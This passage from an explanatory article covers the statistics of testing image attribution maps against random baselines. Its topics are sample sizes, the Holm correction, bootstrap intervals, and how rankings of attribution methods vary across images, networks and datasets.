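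| Images | Random draws per image | Model runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 5 | 600 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,100 | 0.020 |
| 300 | 1 | 600 | 0.014 |

The model doesn't need to be run on the untouched image, because that prediction cancels out of the margin. For the same 600 runs, 300 images with one draw each give a much more precise average than 100 images with five draws each. One fresh draw per image can therefore be enough to estimate an average over hundreds of images, but it can't show how much the margin varies between random regions in the same image. To measure that variation, 99 or more draws per image on a smaller set of images would be reasonable.

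The balance between drawing more random regions and adding more images changes when the attribution maps are slow to compute. Kuturin and colleagues needed 44.9 seconds to make an occlusion map and 0.04 seconds to make a random one. Each map also needs its own removal test, but with a method as slow as occlusion, several extra random draws take less time than adding another image.

Full deletion curves multiply the number of model runs by the number of steps. Twenty random orders on 1,000 images would take 4.48 million runs with 224 steps, or 400,000 with steps of 5%. It takes less compute to run one to five random orders per image for the curve and use the larger number of draws only at one or two cut-offs chosen in advance.

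### Correcting for many maps

Testing many maps makes a false success more likely. If none of 17 maps were better than random and the tests were independent, there would be a 58% chance that at least one passed at the 5% level. Real tests share images and often random regions, so the true figure will differ, but the risk still grows with the number of maps.

The Holm correction deals with this by sorting the p-values from lowest to highest. The tester multiplies the lowest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. At least one p-value therefore has to be no higher than 0.05 divided by the number of tests. This sets a minimum number of random draws for the rank test:

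| Random draws | Lowest possible p | Most tests for which that p can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 5 |
| 250 | 0.004 | 12 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 50 |

The limit affected one of Kadir and Sonntag's main results. When they blocked the heads' view of the image, seven of the 12 discovered sets beat all their random sets. Only two, the ones with 250 random sets each, remained significant after the Holm correction, with a corrected p of 12/251, or 0.048. The other five had only 20 random sets each, so they would have failed however large their effects were. Their p couldn't fall below 1/21, which is 0.48 after multiplying by ten, the Holm factor for the third-lowest p.

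A tester who uses bootstrap intervals can widen them instead. For 17 maps, a 99.7% interval for each map keeps the overall risk of a false result at about 5%. Intervals this wide need more than 2,000 resamples, because only about three of 2,000 would fall beyond each end.

Kuturin and colleagues judged each map by its own 95% interval. The weakest of the 12 attribution maps that beat random on edited photographs had a margin of 0.045, with an interval from 0.019 to 0.073. If the bootstrap means are roughly normal, a 99.7% interval would still just exclude zero, but it might include zero if resampling by scene widened it substantially.

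In a 2025 comparison by Skliarov and colleagues, which Kuturin and colleagues cite, several methods still beat random after such a correction. According to *A Comparative Evaluation of Explainability Techniques for Image Data*, a summary by the AI services company OwnYourAI, Skliarov and colleagues tested six attribution methods on three convolutional networks and three datasets: CIFAR-10, Imagenette and SVHN (photographed house numbers). Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had the lowest deletion areas.

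Neither account includes the names of the successful methods, the correction used, or the margins. A correction was needed because testing each method once on every combination of network and dataset would give 54 comparisons, and an average of 2.7 would pass at the 5% level even if no map were better than random.

Choosing the map that did best is another form of multiple testing. Its margin will tend to be too high on the images used to choose it, so the tester should measure the margin again on new images.

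### Rankings that change from image to image

A map can have a precisely estimated positive mean margin and still do worse than random regions on many images. If margins follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.20, then 10,000 images give a 95% interval for the mean of 0.046 to 0.054, but the map does worse than the average random region on 40% of the images. A paper should therefore report the share of images on which the map does better, along with the mean margin.

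Tomsett and colleagues measured how consistently faithfulness scores rank attribution methods from one image to the next. They compared an edge map with four methods: plain gradients, gradient × input, SHAP (which divides the output among the pixels using a rule from game theory) and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation). For each image, they ranked the five maps by score. They then calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, treating each image as a rater:

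α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement between the images' rankings, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than expected by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

The highest value was 0.48, which came from replacing the 100 highest-scoring pixels, about a tenth of each image, with the mean colour. This table gives alpha after 100 removals:

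| Removal order and replacement | With the edge map | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first, mean colour | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Highest scores first, random colours | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Lowest scores first, mean colour | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Lowest scores first, random colours | 0.28 | 0.28 |

When the highest-scoring pixels were removed first, the edge map raised the agreement between rankings across images because it ranked low on most of them. The real attribution methods were harder to tell apart. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that an average ranking does not reliably predict which map will be the most faithful on a new image.

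A low alpha doesn't necessarily mean the test is faulty, because two equally good methods will swap places from image to image, which lowers the agreement even if every score is accurate. But Tomsett and colleagues also found that the *average* rankings depended on the test. When they replaced pixels with the mean colour, gradient × input ranked best if they started with the highest-scoring pixels and worst if they started with the lowest-scoring ones. In the second test, even the edge map ranked in the top two.

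Later work found similar changes between networks and datasets. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, ranked eight attribution methods in 26 settings, using six convolutional networks, four datasets and both removal orders. They compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation and counted anything above 0.8 as strong agreement:

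| What changed | Pairs of rankings in strong agreement |
|---|---|
| Network | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Removal order | 0 of 9 |

Duan and colleagues tried ROAD's imputation in four settings and found no strong agreement between the rankings from any two, although it had made rankings more consistent in Rong and colleagues' experiments. Rankings were much more stable over the course of training. For one network, the ranking after 200 passes through the training data was almost the same as after 100 or 150.

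With only eight methods, a few near-ties can lower the correlation considerably. None of the eight is a random map, so a change in a method's rank doesn't show whether it still beats random. A method could fall from second to sixth on a new dataset and still beat random by a wide margin, or stay second while doing no better than random.
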